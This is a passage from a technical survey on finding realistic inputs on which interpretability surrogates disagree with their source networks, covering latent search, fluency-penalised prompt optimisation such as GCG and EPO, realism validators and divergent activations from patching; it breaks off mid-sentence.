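A latent search cannot find a disagreement on an input that the generator cannot produce. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Stable Diffusion. GANs are particularly prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of example in its training data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to limit mode collapse by monitoring the training and choosing settings that brought the generated images statistically closer to the real ones, but rare objects may still be missing from the generator's output.

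The Boolean example shows how this can hide a disagreement. Suppose the inputs are noisy voltages, so that (1.25, −1.25, 1, 1) can occur. The source network outputs 0.5 there and the surrogate outputs 0. Suppose also the generator learned from records in which a and b always had opposite signs, as did c and d. It produces only inputs of the form (u, −u, v, −v), with u and v between −1 and 1. The network and the surrogate agree exactly on all these inputs, so the search would find no disagreement however long it ran.

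If the generator has an encoder, a tester can look for regions the generator misses by encoding real inputs and decoding them again. Zaheer and colleagues' theory for ordinary distillation assumes that the decoded input is nearly the same as the original. If an input comes back badly changed, the search probably can't reach the region around it, but the tester can still run the surrogate and the network on that input directly.

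The search can also leave the codes on which the generator was trained. DiffGAN begins with values between −1 and 1, but mixing two codes can produce values outside that range. In its mixing formula, a new value is

½[(1 + β)v₁ + (1 − β)v₂],

where v₁ and v₂ are the parents' values and β is random. If v₁ = 0.8, v₂ = −0.8 and β = 1.5, the new value is 1.2. Training gives the generator no reason to produce anything sensible from such codes, and a search that rewards disagreement may favour them if the results confuse one of the models. Limiting Z prevents this. For a range from −1 to 1, the tester can cut off values at the ends. If the generator was trained on codes of 100 independent standard normal values, nearly all of them had a length close to 10, so the tester can keep the length near 10.

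In practice, DiG-IN's settings keep the initial noise close to its starting values. The step size for the noise is 0.00025, so 15 rounds should change each value by less than 0.01, while typical values have a magnitude of around 1. The step size for the vectors that encode the prompt is 100 times larger, and these vectors could reach values that no written prompt would produce.

Ordinary codes can produce artefacts too. A GAN's output usually changes continuously with its code, so a path from a code for a 3 to a code for an 8 has to pass through images that are partly both. Two classifiers are especially likely to disagree on these images, so the search tends to select some of the generator's least realistic outputs. The images it returns can therefore look worse than a random sample from the generator.

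Finally, the generator may leave traces, or fingerprints, in everything it produces, such as a faint regular texture or slightly over-smooth edges. A surrogate fitted to real images might respond to these traces differently from its network, even where a person sees nothing wrong. The disagreement would then be real, but caused by the generator rather than by the object in the picture.

To help detect disagreements caused by the generator's fingerprint, a tester can compare the disagreement rates on real images, on the same images after encoding and decoding, and on random images generated without a search. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with its network on 2% of real images and on 12% of the same images after decoding. The generator's changes would then account for most of the disagreements on the decoded images. If there is no encoder, the tester can look for real images with the same content,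 as Augustin and colleagues did with the stone bridges. If the surrogate and the network also disagree on those, a fingerprint is an unlikely explanation.

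## How can a search over text be kept fluent?

A search over text has to replace whole tokens, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", whereas a search over images can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token replacements, and there are more than 10⁵⁶ prompts of that length.

Gradients can still suggest which replacements to try. Looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a "one-hot" vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The search can compute a gradient for every entry in this list, including entries for tokens that aren't in the prompt. If gᵢ(v) is the gradient for token v at position i, replacing token u with v should change the objective by roughly gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(u). Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research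 on attacking chatbots, shortlists the tokens with the best gradients. It then runs the model on random swaps from the shortlist and keeps the best one.

These estimates are rough because a gradient describes very small changes and a swap is a large one. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to look for text that strongly activates SAE latents, which are directions inside a language model that each tend to respond to one concept. The swaps that helped used tokens from the bottom of the shortlist almost as often as tokens from the top, although the top supplied more than its share of the big gains. Results also varied between runs from the same starting prompt, and the typical gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the latent's highest activation on real text.

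Nothing in GCG favours real language, and its prompts usually turn into gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

### Putting a price on improbable text

The usual remedy is a penalised search in which a language model measures how unrealistic the text is:

maximise D(f(x), s(x)) − λ · H(x) over all texts x, where

H(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with the sum running over the n tokens.

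Here p is the probability that the language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. H(x) is the cross-entropy, and researchers call a text fluent if its cross-entropy is low. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power H. A cross-entropy of 3.7 is a perplexity of about 40, the same as if each token were one of 40 equally likely options.

The number λ sets how much the disagreement must grow to justify each added unit of cross-entropy. If λ is 0.5, a swap that raises the cross-entropy from 4 to 6 is worth making only if it adds more than 1 to the disagreement. At λ = 0 the search ignores fluency, and at a very high λ it settles on bland sentences even if the surrogate and the network agree on them. The right value depends on the scale of D. KL divergences between a circuit and its network can exceed 10, and at λ = 1 a gain of 10 would justify raising the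 cross-entropy from 4 to almost 14, at which point the text is gibberish.

Because H is an average, a long text can contain a strange token and still have a low H. Suppose a swap raises one token's negative log-probability from 3 to 15 and leaves the others unchanged. This adds 1 to the cross-entropy of a 12-token prompt, but only 0.12 to that of a 100-token prompt.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

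It is hard to know the best λ in advance, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, search with several values at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for fluent text that maximises some feature of a model, such as the activation of one neuron. It works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
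2. For each prompt, use gradients to shortlist 512 tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and replace one token in each copy with one from the shortlist.
4. Compute the feature and the cross-entropy for all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the best combined score, whichever prompt it came from.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in all. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and rebuild the population from it, which helps the search escape dead ends.

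The result is a set of prompts along a Pareto frontier, meaning that no prompt found has both a higher feature value and a lower cross-entropy than any of them. In one experiment, the feature was the lead of the token "grand" over its closest rival in the output of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The search rejected prompts that contained the target word, because otherwise it often just repeated it. These are four of the prompts it found, with a value of λ at which each one scores best of the four:

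| Prompt | Perplexity | Lead of "grand" | Best at λ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | 47 | −2.22 | 10 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 115 | 3.48 | 3 |
| Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 211 | 4.23 | 1 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 1,481 | 4.87 | 0.1 |

Most of the gain comes at low perplexity. Raising perplexity from 47 to 115 adds 5.7 to the lead, while raising it from 115 to 1,481 adds only 1.4. A tester who sees the whole frontier can tell whether a large effect needs strange text or also appears in nearly ordinary text. In the Pile, a large collection of text, 12-token snippets had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat any cross-entropy below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as within the normal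 range.

Fluent prompts from EPO don't always beat real text. For one neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", EPO's prompts at a cross-entropy of 4 produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best snippets from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But when Thompson and colleagues tried to push the model's internal state in random directions, with prompts limited to a cross-entropy below 6, EPO did slightly worse than picking the best snippets from 100 million tokens. If a large dataset exists for the intended use, ranking it by disagreement may therefore work as well as a fluent search.

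### Getting stuck, and the cost of fluency

EPO often gets stuck because it changes one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone produces a non-word, so the search may never reach a better word that requires changing both. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of making larger changes. In one version, GPT-4o rewrites the prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, every 15 rounds the search freezes the tokens that contribute most to the target, along with some random ones, and a second language model fills in the rest.

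They tested these methods on 205 SAE latents and counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The fill-in version reached a higher activation than ordinary EPO on 60% of the latents and a lower one on 37%. Ordinary EPO beat GPT-4o alone on 97%, even though GPT-4o had a description of each latent and example texts that activated it. The upper limit of 9 allows a perplexity of about 8,100, so some of the winning prompts may have been quite strange.

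A fluency penalty also makes the search weaker. When Cardoso and colleagues added one to GCG, the search reached lower activations at higher values of λ. Three people also rated how clearly the prompts showed what each of 60 latents responds to, and the ratings were nearly the same with λ = 1 as with no penalty. The similar ratings are no reason to drop the penalty from a disagreement search, where its purpose is realism. But if a search with a high λ finds no disagreement, the penalty may have stopped it from reaching one.

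Their own method, ADAPT, lessens this problem by gradually raising the penalty's weight, λ, so the search can explore freely at first. It can also penalize only cross-entropy above a threshold. A disagreement search could use such a threshold to avoid rewarding text for being more predictable than ordinary writing.

### From one feature to a disagreement

EPO and ADAPT maximise a feature of one model. A tester could adapt them to compare a surrogate with its network by replacing the feature with D(f(x), s(x)). If both models predict the next token, D could be the KL divergence between their predictions at the end of the prompt. At each step, the tester would run every candidate through the network, the surrogate and the language model that scores fluency, then pass the gradient of the whole objective back through all three.

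This requires all three models to divide text into the same tokens, so that a swap makes the same change to each model's input. A circuit or replacement model uses the same tokens as its network, but the scoring model may not. The source network could score fluency itself, but then any nonsense it gives a high probability would count as fluent. A separate scoring model reduces this risk, and Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models led to prompts that were easier for people to understand.

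*Model-diff* (2024) comes closer to such a comparison, although neither of the two language models it compares is a surrogate for the other. It samples low-perplexity text and estimates how many inputs produce each level of difference between the models' predictions. These estimates could show whether large disagreements are rare or common, which a frontier of eight prompts cannot.

### Sentences that divide two models

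In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for text on which two language models disagree. They wanted to know which of nine models best matched people's sense of how likely a sentence is. Two were based only on counts of how often pairs or triples of words occur together (2-gram and 3-gram), two were recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), and five were transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2). The 100 participants, all native English speakers, saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to encounter in the world.

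With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly made the same choices, and there were no significant differences in how well they matched people's. The researchers then selected "controversial" pairs from natural text, in which one model gives a high probability only to the first sentence and another model only to the second. Finally, they made new sentences by changing natural ones. Starting from a natural sentence n, they looked for a sentence s that solves

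minimise log p(s | A) subject to log p(s | B) ≥ log p(n | B),

where A and B are the two models. The search replaced one word at a time from a list of 29,157, and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. Swapping the roles of A and B gave a second sentence, so each model gave a higher probability to a different one. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 finds much less likely but ELECTRA does not. With the roles swapped, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

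Golan and colleagues compared how well each model predicted a person's choices with how well the other participants' majority choice predicted them. On controversial natural pairs, six of the nine models did significantly worse than the majority. On synthetic pairs, all except GPT-2 did. The RNN and the two word-counting models fell far below 50%, the score for guessing. In each pair the two models make opposite choices, so only one can match a person's choice. The scores therefore rank the models but don't show how often they would be wrong on everyday sentences.

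Synthetic pairs probably separated the models further for two reasons. First, selection can only use sentences that somebody has written, while replacing words can keep increasing the disagreement. Second, words that often occur next to each other in real sentences usually make sense together, so even the 2-gram model did quite well on random pairs, but replacing words can break this link. A surrogate that similarly relies on which words occur together could have high fidelity on natural text, and a synthetic search would be more likely to expose it.

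But the synthetic sentences were often not realistic. The constraint ensured that model B gave the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. When participants compared the two directly, they still tended to choose the original. In the pairing with GPT-2 as model B and the 2-gram model as model A, people preferred the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 cases. These are some of the worst examples, and all ten people who saw each pair chose the original:

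| Model B | Original sentence (log-probability) | New sentence (log-probability) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | I always cover for him and make excuses. (−36.46) | We either wish for it or ourselves do. (−36.15) |
| ELECTRA | One of the ones I did required it. (−35.97) | Many of the years I did done so. (−35.77) |
| BERT | There were no guns in the Bronze Age. (−48.48) | There is rich finds from the Bronze Age. (−48.46) |

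A search that relies on one language model to measure fluency will tend to find text that the model wrongly scores as fluent. Using several models may help, because people usually agreed that a sentence had become less likely when any one of the models gave it a lower probability. A tester could accept new text only if every model gives it at least as high a probability as the original.

The choice of fluency score also matters. BERT predicts missing words from the text on both sides, and a popular score for such models adds up the log-probability of each token given all the others. Under this score, "Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone" was far more fluent than "I found so many in things and called", though all 30 people who saw the pair disagreed. Long words made of several tokens get high scores because each part is easy to guess from the rest. On random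 natural sentences, this score had matched people's judgements at least as well as the researchers' own score, so the flaw became visible only when a search exploited it.

Golan and colleagues suggest extending their method to models for specific tasks, using a language model to restrict the search to text such as movie reviews or medical questions. This would be close to searching for inputs on which a surrogate and its network disagree. They warn that keeping such sentences well formed is harder than it seems.

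### Training a model to write the inputs

Instead of replacing tokens, a tester can have a language model write whole inputs. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, trained one to do this for models that answer questions about images. Their system, AuditDM, works like this:

1. Give a real image to the "auditor", a copy of Google's Gemma3-4B model.
2. The auditor writes a new question about the image, an instruction for editing it, or a caption from which an image generator makes a new version.
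3. Put the resulting question and image to the target model and to a reference, which is either a second model or a group of models.
4. Reward the auditor with 1 if the answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't.
5. Update the auditor by reinforcement learning to make rewarded outputs more likely, and repeat for 1,000 steps.

This method needs no gradients from the models under test. Once trained, the auditor can generate a test in a single pass, without a separate search for each image.

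Liu and colleagues treat a disagreement as the target's error. They assume that a question is meaningful and answerable if the reference models agree on its answer, and that the target is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong. When they checked 1,000 disagreements by hand, the target was wrong in 81.3%, both answers were acceptable in 11.5%, and the image didn't contain the answer in 7.2%.

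In a separate test with 20,000 attempts, 91.1% of the trained auditor's inputs exposed an error in PaliGemma2-3B, a small Google model. The rate was 21.4% for the same system without training, which had only instructions to write challenging inputs. Two other AI models supplied most of the labels, and people checked only the cases where those two differed. The gap between the trained and untrained versions is large, but the 91.1% may be too high, because it covers every input the auditor wrote, while the manual check found fewer real errors even among disagreements.

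AuditDM also found differences that overall scores did not show. The 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2 generally does better than the 3-billion one, but it was worse at counting and recognising colours, and more likely to describe things that weren't there. Small edits to irrelevant objects sometimes changed the larger model's answer but not the smaller one's.

A surrogate could replace the target, with the source network as the reference, although Liu and colleagues did not try this. The test would then need neither assumption, because it would not depend on a correct answer. The surrogate would have to produce whole answers, which a replacement model can do but a decision tree usually cannot. For surrogates that only predict the next token, the reward could be the KL divergence. However, training the auditor takes a lot of compute. For one target model, it took 29 hours on 16 high-end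 graphics processors.

AuditDM relies mainly on the auditor's original training and its instructions to keep inputs realistic. The instructions require edits to "remain plausible in the real world". The reward depends only on disagreement, so the auditor could drift towards odd inputs if they get a higher reward. It could also settle on a few kinds of question that reliably produce disagreement and leave other disagreements unexplored.

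### What fluency misses

Fluency concerns how predictable the wording is, and predictable wording can describe something implausible. "My grandmother was born in 1450 and still drives to work" reads easily, but few people would type it seriously. Plausibility also depends on where the text is used. A well-written clause from a shipping contract is ordinary in a law firm but very unlikely as a message to a recipe assistant. A general language model that scores the clause by itself gives it the same cross-entropy in both settings.

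Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between people's ratings of fluency and cross-entropy on a sample of texts. This is compatible with the results on synthetic sentences, because a score can separate good text from gibberish and still fail on the texts that a search finds by exploiting it. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repeated words, which is why they set both a lower and an upper limit on it.

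In one test, EPO had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would describe the plan as "rash". It produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". This made "rash" more likely by suggesting a skin condition. The edit met the numerical target, but it doesn't show how the model judges policies.

A fluency limit can also exclude text that people write. Users make typing errors, leave sentences unfinished, switch languages and paste in error logs. Thompson and colleagues found that the neuron for "example" also responds to misspellings, such as "For exampl," at the end of one prompt. The prompt's cross-entropy is 6.85, so their limit of 6 would exclude it, although such typos are common. If cross-entropy followed a normal distribution, the same limit would exclude about 2% of genuine snippets from the Pile.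 The share could be much higher for hurried messages to a chatbot. A tester can instead set the limits from a sample of real messages, but a wider range also admits more gibberish from the search. Some prompts that look meaningless also change a model's behaviour reliably, so an attacker may type them on purpose.

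## How can one tell whether a found input is realistic?

Every method so far lets some odd inputs through, so a tester who finds a large disagreement still has to judge whether the input is realistic. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They point out that a valid input isn't necessarily realistic. A digitally altered photograph of a dog, for example, can be easy to recognise and still look very unrealistic. An input that looks realistic can also be off-distribution, because a picture can look real to everyone and still carry traces that real pictures lack.

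### High likelihood and typical inputs

Accepting the inputs to which a density model assigns a high likelihood can let in unrealistic ones, even if the model is perfect. Suppose the real data were 32 × 32 colour images of pure static, whose 3,072 values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1. The log-density of an image x is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so the image with the highest density has every value at 0 and is a plain grey square. Its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of an ordinary sample.

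But no sample will ever look like that grey square. The length ‖x‖ of a sample is nearly always within 3 of √3072 (about 55.4), and fewer than one sample in a trillion has a length below 50. The chance that a sample falls in a region depends on the region's volume as well as its density, and the region around the grey square has almost no volume. An input is typical if its log-density is close to the average for real samples, so the grey square is extremely atypical even though it is the most probable input.

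Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found something similar in trained image models. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They then measured the likelihood of other images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
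|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| A single constant colour | 0.589 |

A Glow model trained on photographs with no house numbers assigned a much higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training data. Two other kinds of density model, a PixelCNN and a VAE, did the same. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs.

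Nalisnick and colleagues trace this to variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the photographs. The static example behaves the same way. Images with a variance of 0.8 instead of 1 would have an average log-density about 307 higher than real samples, because they lie closer to the grey square. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the gap:

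(1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

where σ² is the variance of the model's latent distribution, the α's depend on its weights, and the three numbers are the differences in variance for the three colour channels. No choice of weights can make this negative, so further training would not help. Averaging five separately trained models did not help either. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the explanation predicts.

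Diffusion models can also assign high likelihood to unrealistic images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks out high-likelihood images. Depending on its settings, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. In one test, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the sampler's image at any noise level. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. Images with smaller compressed files also tended to have higher likelihoods. The correlation was 97%, though heavily blurred copies in the set probably strengthened it.

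A search that adds λ · log p(x) to its objective may therefore drift towards bland images. A typicality test can correct this by rejecting inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. The search would then penalise the distance between log p(x) and its average on real data. The lower limit on cross-entropy that Graham and colleagues set for text has a similar effect.

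An input can have a typical likelihood and still be unrealistic. In the static example, an image with one value at 55.4 and all the others at 0 has exactly the right length, and therefore a typical log-density, but no sample looks like it. Other fixes change the model. Nalisnick and colleagues mention one method that combines an ensemble with a different score, and another that shows the model examples of foreign data during training. The second works best if the tester already knows what kind of unrealistic input to expect, but a search may find a new kind.

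### Reconstruction error compared with people

An autoencoder, such as the VAE described earlier, usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that rely on this, the VAE threshold from Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on training images and rejects any input whose error exceeds a chosen threshold. Riccio and Tonella set that threshold so that it should reject only 0.01% of real images.

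One study used five test generators, including DeepXplore, to produce images that a classifier got wrong. Each tool made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, and four also made 20 larger photographs based on ImageNet. Two people judged each image, out of 220 assessors in all, and the comparison left out images on which the two disagreed. Automated validators accepted 84% of the images as valid. People accepted an average of 96% of the digits, 81% of the house numbers and about 88% of the photographs.

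The headline result is that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. Their detailed counts are less encouraging. People accepted most of the images, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. These are some of the largest gaps:

| Tool and images | Valid according to people | VAE threshold | SelfOracle |
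|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, digits | 81% | 35% | 35% |
| DLFuzz, digits | 100% | 37% | 85% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 61% | 0% | 1% |
| Sinvad, photographs | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The validators reject some valid images and accept some invalid ones. DeepJanus draws house numbers in black and white. People can often read them, but they look nothing like the training photographs, so the validators rejected nearly all of them. For DeepXplore's digits, both validators accepted all 18 images that people called invalid and rejected most of the valid ones. Over the whole study, people called 95 images invalid, of which the VAE threshold caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. Excluding DeepJanus's house numbers leaves 65 invalid images, of which the VAE threshold caught 10 and SelfOracle none.

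On ImageNet, the validators accepted every input. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the autoencoders had learned so many low-level features from these varied photographs that they could rebuild almost any image, including an incoherent patchwork of real textures. The ImageNet percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 photographs per tool.

Newer work improves on this mainly by involving people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of how an altered image differs from its original. A simple classifier uses these measures to decide whether the alteration is acceptable, and a person reviews the uncertain cases. The method averaged 97% accuracy on a public dataset and on images of power-grid equipment with artificial snow, rain or fog. It was at least 12.9% more accurate than two methods that use a single measure,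 one of them reconstruction error. However, it can't be used on images generated from a random code, because they have no original to compare with.

Automatic screening also leaves plenty for people to reject. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a GAN to make images near a classifier's decision boundary and screened them by the classifier's confidence and by similarity measures. People then accepted only 44% to 80% of the digits, 52% to 68% of small photographs and 88% to 100% of clothing images. Much of the variation depended on truncation, which moves each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

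w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

For digits, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the acceptance rate from 44% to 80% but reduced a measure of variety from 0.194 to 0.152. Each rate comes from only 25 images, so small differences mean little. The lost variety matters for a disagreement search because some disagreements may occur only on unusual inputs.

### What people can and cannot judge

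When people judge test inputs, their answers depend on what they are asked. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that alters test photographs with a diffusion model. Assessors correctly classified 99.7% of 300 altered images, which shows that the alterations preserved the labels, but an image can keep its label and still show something that would never happen. Riccio and Tonella likewise asked people which digit or object an image showed, if any. For a disagreement search, a better question is whether the input could plausibly come from the camera or user that the claim covers.

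People also disagree with each other about whether an input is valid. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors gave conflicting verdicts on 24% to 32% of each tool's house numbers. Leaving these out makes the results cleaner, but it removes the cases that are hardest to judge.

People can miss differences that a classifier detects. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 19 graduate students with experience in machine learning tried to tell apart images from two leading diffusion models. They did little better than guessing, even with reference images, while a standard image classifier trained on the task was right 99.66% of the time.

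### Training a classifier to spot the difference

A tester can use the same approach to check found inputs, by training a classifier on equal numbers of real and found inputs and testing it on new ones. If the two groups come from the same distribution, its accuracy should be close to 50%. The best possible classifier would give an input x the probability

c(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_found(x))

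of being real. An input with c(x) = 0.01 is therefore 99 times as probable among the found inputs as among the real ones. This compares two densities, so a plain image gets no automatic advantage from having a high density under both.

You et al. trained classifiers to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images generated by diffusion models trained on ImageNet. Most of the classifiers were over 98% accurate, and one given only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each image reached 99.78%. The differences seem to lie mainly in fine detail, because accuracy fell when the researchers kept only the coarsest patterns. In a control with two sets of images from the same generator, accuracy was between 50% and 51%, about chance.

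They then tried to make the generated images more realistic. They trained a classifier to separate 100,000 real images from 100,000 made by a diffusion model called ADM, and used its gradient to steer ADM towards images that the classifier would label real. Classifiers identified 96.19% of the images as fake without this guidance and 79.88% with it. You and colleagues do not say whether the same classifier both steered and scored the guided images. If it did, part of the drop may come from images that fool this classifier.

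An image made by a good generator is not necessarily on-distribution in the strict sense. Looking real may be enough if the traces affect neither the surrogate nor the source network. But the classifiers that detected these traces were ordinary image networks, so a source network could respond to them too. The earlier test of encoding and decoding real images can show whether the traces affect a particular pair of models.

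Accuracy near 50% can also mean that the classifier is too weak. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained from scratch distinguished real from generated images with only 53% to 57% accuracy. The same architectures reached 89% to nearly 100% when they were first pretrained on ImageNet.

A classifier's high accuracy can also mislead because a disagreement search selects unusual inputs, which the classifier might separate from ordinary data even if every one were real. In the indirect-object experiments, the classifier could have learned that the worst sentences often mention a kiss or a necklace. A fairer test compares the found inputs with real inputs on which the surrogate and network also disagree, if there are enough of them.

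### Signals inside the source network

For text, the source network's activations may show that an optimiser produced a prompt. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied this in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories. For each natural prompt, they used GCG to find a second prompt with a similar effect on the model's output. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", GCG found a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas".

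For the two models whose training text could be examined, optimised prompts used rarer tokens than natural ones and spread their choices more evenly across tokens. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the optimised prompts for Pythia-1.4B, one of the two models, scored 0.93 and the natural ones 0.80. A tester can check an input's tokens in this way without running the source network, but genuine messages full of names or code also contain rare tokens.

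Melamed and colleagues then looked at the activations on the last token of each prompt. At each layer, they picked the dimensions whose averages differed most between optimised and natural prompts, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. The classifier separated the two groups with high accuracy even with very few dimensions. Accuracy was close to chance, as expected, when they compared natural prompts with other natural prompts.

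However, it was also close to chance when they compared natural prompts with random ones. Random text is unrealistic, so this signal seems to detect something particular to optimised prompts rather than unnatural text in general, and a prompt that passes could still be gibberish. The optimised prompts also came from a search with no fluency penalty. A search that penalises perplexity would probably use fewer rare tokens, and Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that other optimisation methods may behave differently.

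### Keeping one check out of the search

Any of these scores can guide a search, but a score used this way is then poor evidence that the result is realistic. The search looks for inputs with a large disagreement and a good score, and some of those it finds will be unrealistic inputs that the score rates too highly. This is how Golan and colleagues got their nonsense sentence about Khrushchev and a goldfish.

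This can happen even if the tester uses the score only as a filter at the end. Suppose a filter accepts one in 1,000 unrealistic inputs, and a search produces 100,000 unrealistic inputs with large disagreements and 10 realistic ones. About 100 unrealistic inputs will pass, along with at most 10 realistic ones, so at least nine in ten of the inputs that pass will be unrealistic.

The final check should therefore be one that the search never used and that is likely to make different mistakes. A second density model may not be different enough, since Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE all assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs. A classifier and a human judge are a better pair, because people notice impossible scenes while classifiers respond to texture. If the input fails and the tester adjusts the search until its results pass, the check has become part of the search, and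 the tester needs a new check.

People can judge a random sample of the images that pass the other checks, since a tool like DiffGAN produces hundreds of thousands of images, too many to look at individually. If they look at 100 and find all of them realistic, the share of unrealistic images among the rest is probably below 3%. This estimate doesn't apply to the input with the largest disagreement, which is more likely than most to be an artefact, so someone should look at it directly.

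## Can a realistic input produce unrealistic activations?

An input that passes every realism check can still produce unrealistic internal values, or activations. Surrogates built from parts of a network run on activations that the tester has overwritten or approximated, so later layers may receive activations that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call these divergent representations in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

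Running a circuit on a realistic input can produce unrealistic activations because the tester overwrites every component outside the circuit. Running a replacement model can also produce them because each layer passes its approximation errors to the next. If the output then differs from the source network's, the surrogate may misrepresent how the network works, or the remaining layers may be responding to activations that never occur in normal use.

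### Combining two ordinary states

Suppose a layer has two activations, and real inputs produce only points on or inside a circle of radius r around zero. A patch takes the first activation from one input and the second from another. If the inputs produce (r, 0) and (0, r), the patch produces (r, r), which is r√2 from zero, outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem. In such a box, each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Activations that depend on each other don't fill a box, so some patches between two ordinary inputs will leave the natural region.

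How far a patch moves the activations depends on the type of ablation, which is the method of removing a component's contribution. Let μ be the component's average activation on real inputs, and V its variance, meaning the average squared distance from μ. For illustration, suppose a component outputs 3 for singular subjects and 5 for plural ones, which are equally common, so that μ is 4 and V is 1. A short calculation gives the average squared change:

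| Ablation | Replacement value | Average squared change | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | V + ‖μ‖² | 17 |
| Mean | μ | V | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant that distorts the output least | At least V | At least 1 |
| Resample | The value from a random input | 2V | 2 |
| Causal scrubbing | The value from an input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | Twice the variance among equivalent inputs | 0, if the hypothesis groups subjects by number |

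A smaller change can be less realistic. Mean ablation moves this component less than resampling does, but it sets the component to 4, a value it never takes, while resampling always gives 3 or 5, which it does take. Zero can be a natural value for a component that is usually inactive, but it is far from the values this one takes.

A resampled value can still be inconsistent with the activations around it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes causal scrubbing as a way to keep tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately introduce divergent representations. Both descriptions can be correct, because values that are natural individually may form an unnatural combination.

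These choices affect how good a circuit appears. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in ablation. In a study cited by Liu and Chen, the unwanted interactions in patching grew with the distance between the original and patched activations. This may partly explain why the indirect-object circuit diverged much less from its network when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the corrupted inputs to the clean ones.

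### Errors that accumulate in a replacement model

A replacement model's activations drift as errors pass from layer to layer, even though no values are patched in from a second input. The largest set of transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of only about 11.5%, yet the replacement model built from them missed the original model's top token about half the time.

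The local replacement model removes this drift for a single prompt, p. Let yₗ(p) be the true output of the MLP at layer l and ŷₗ(p) the transcoders' reconstruction of it. The error term is the difference,

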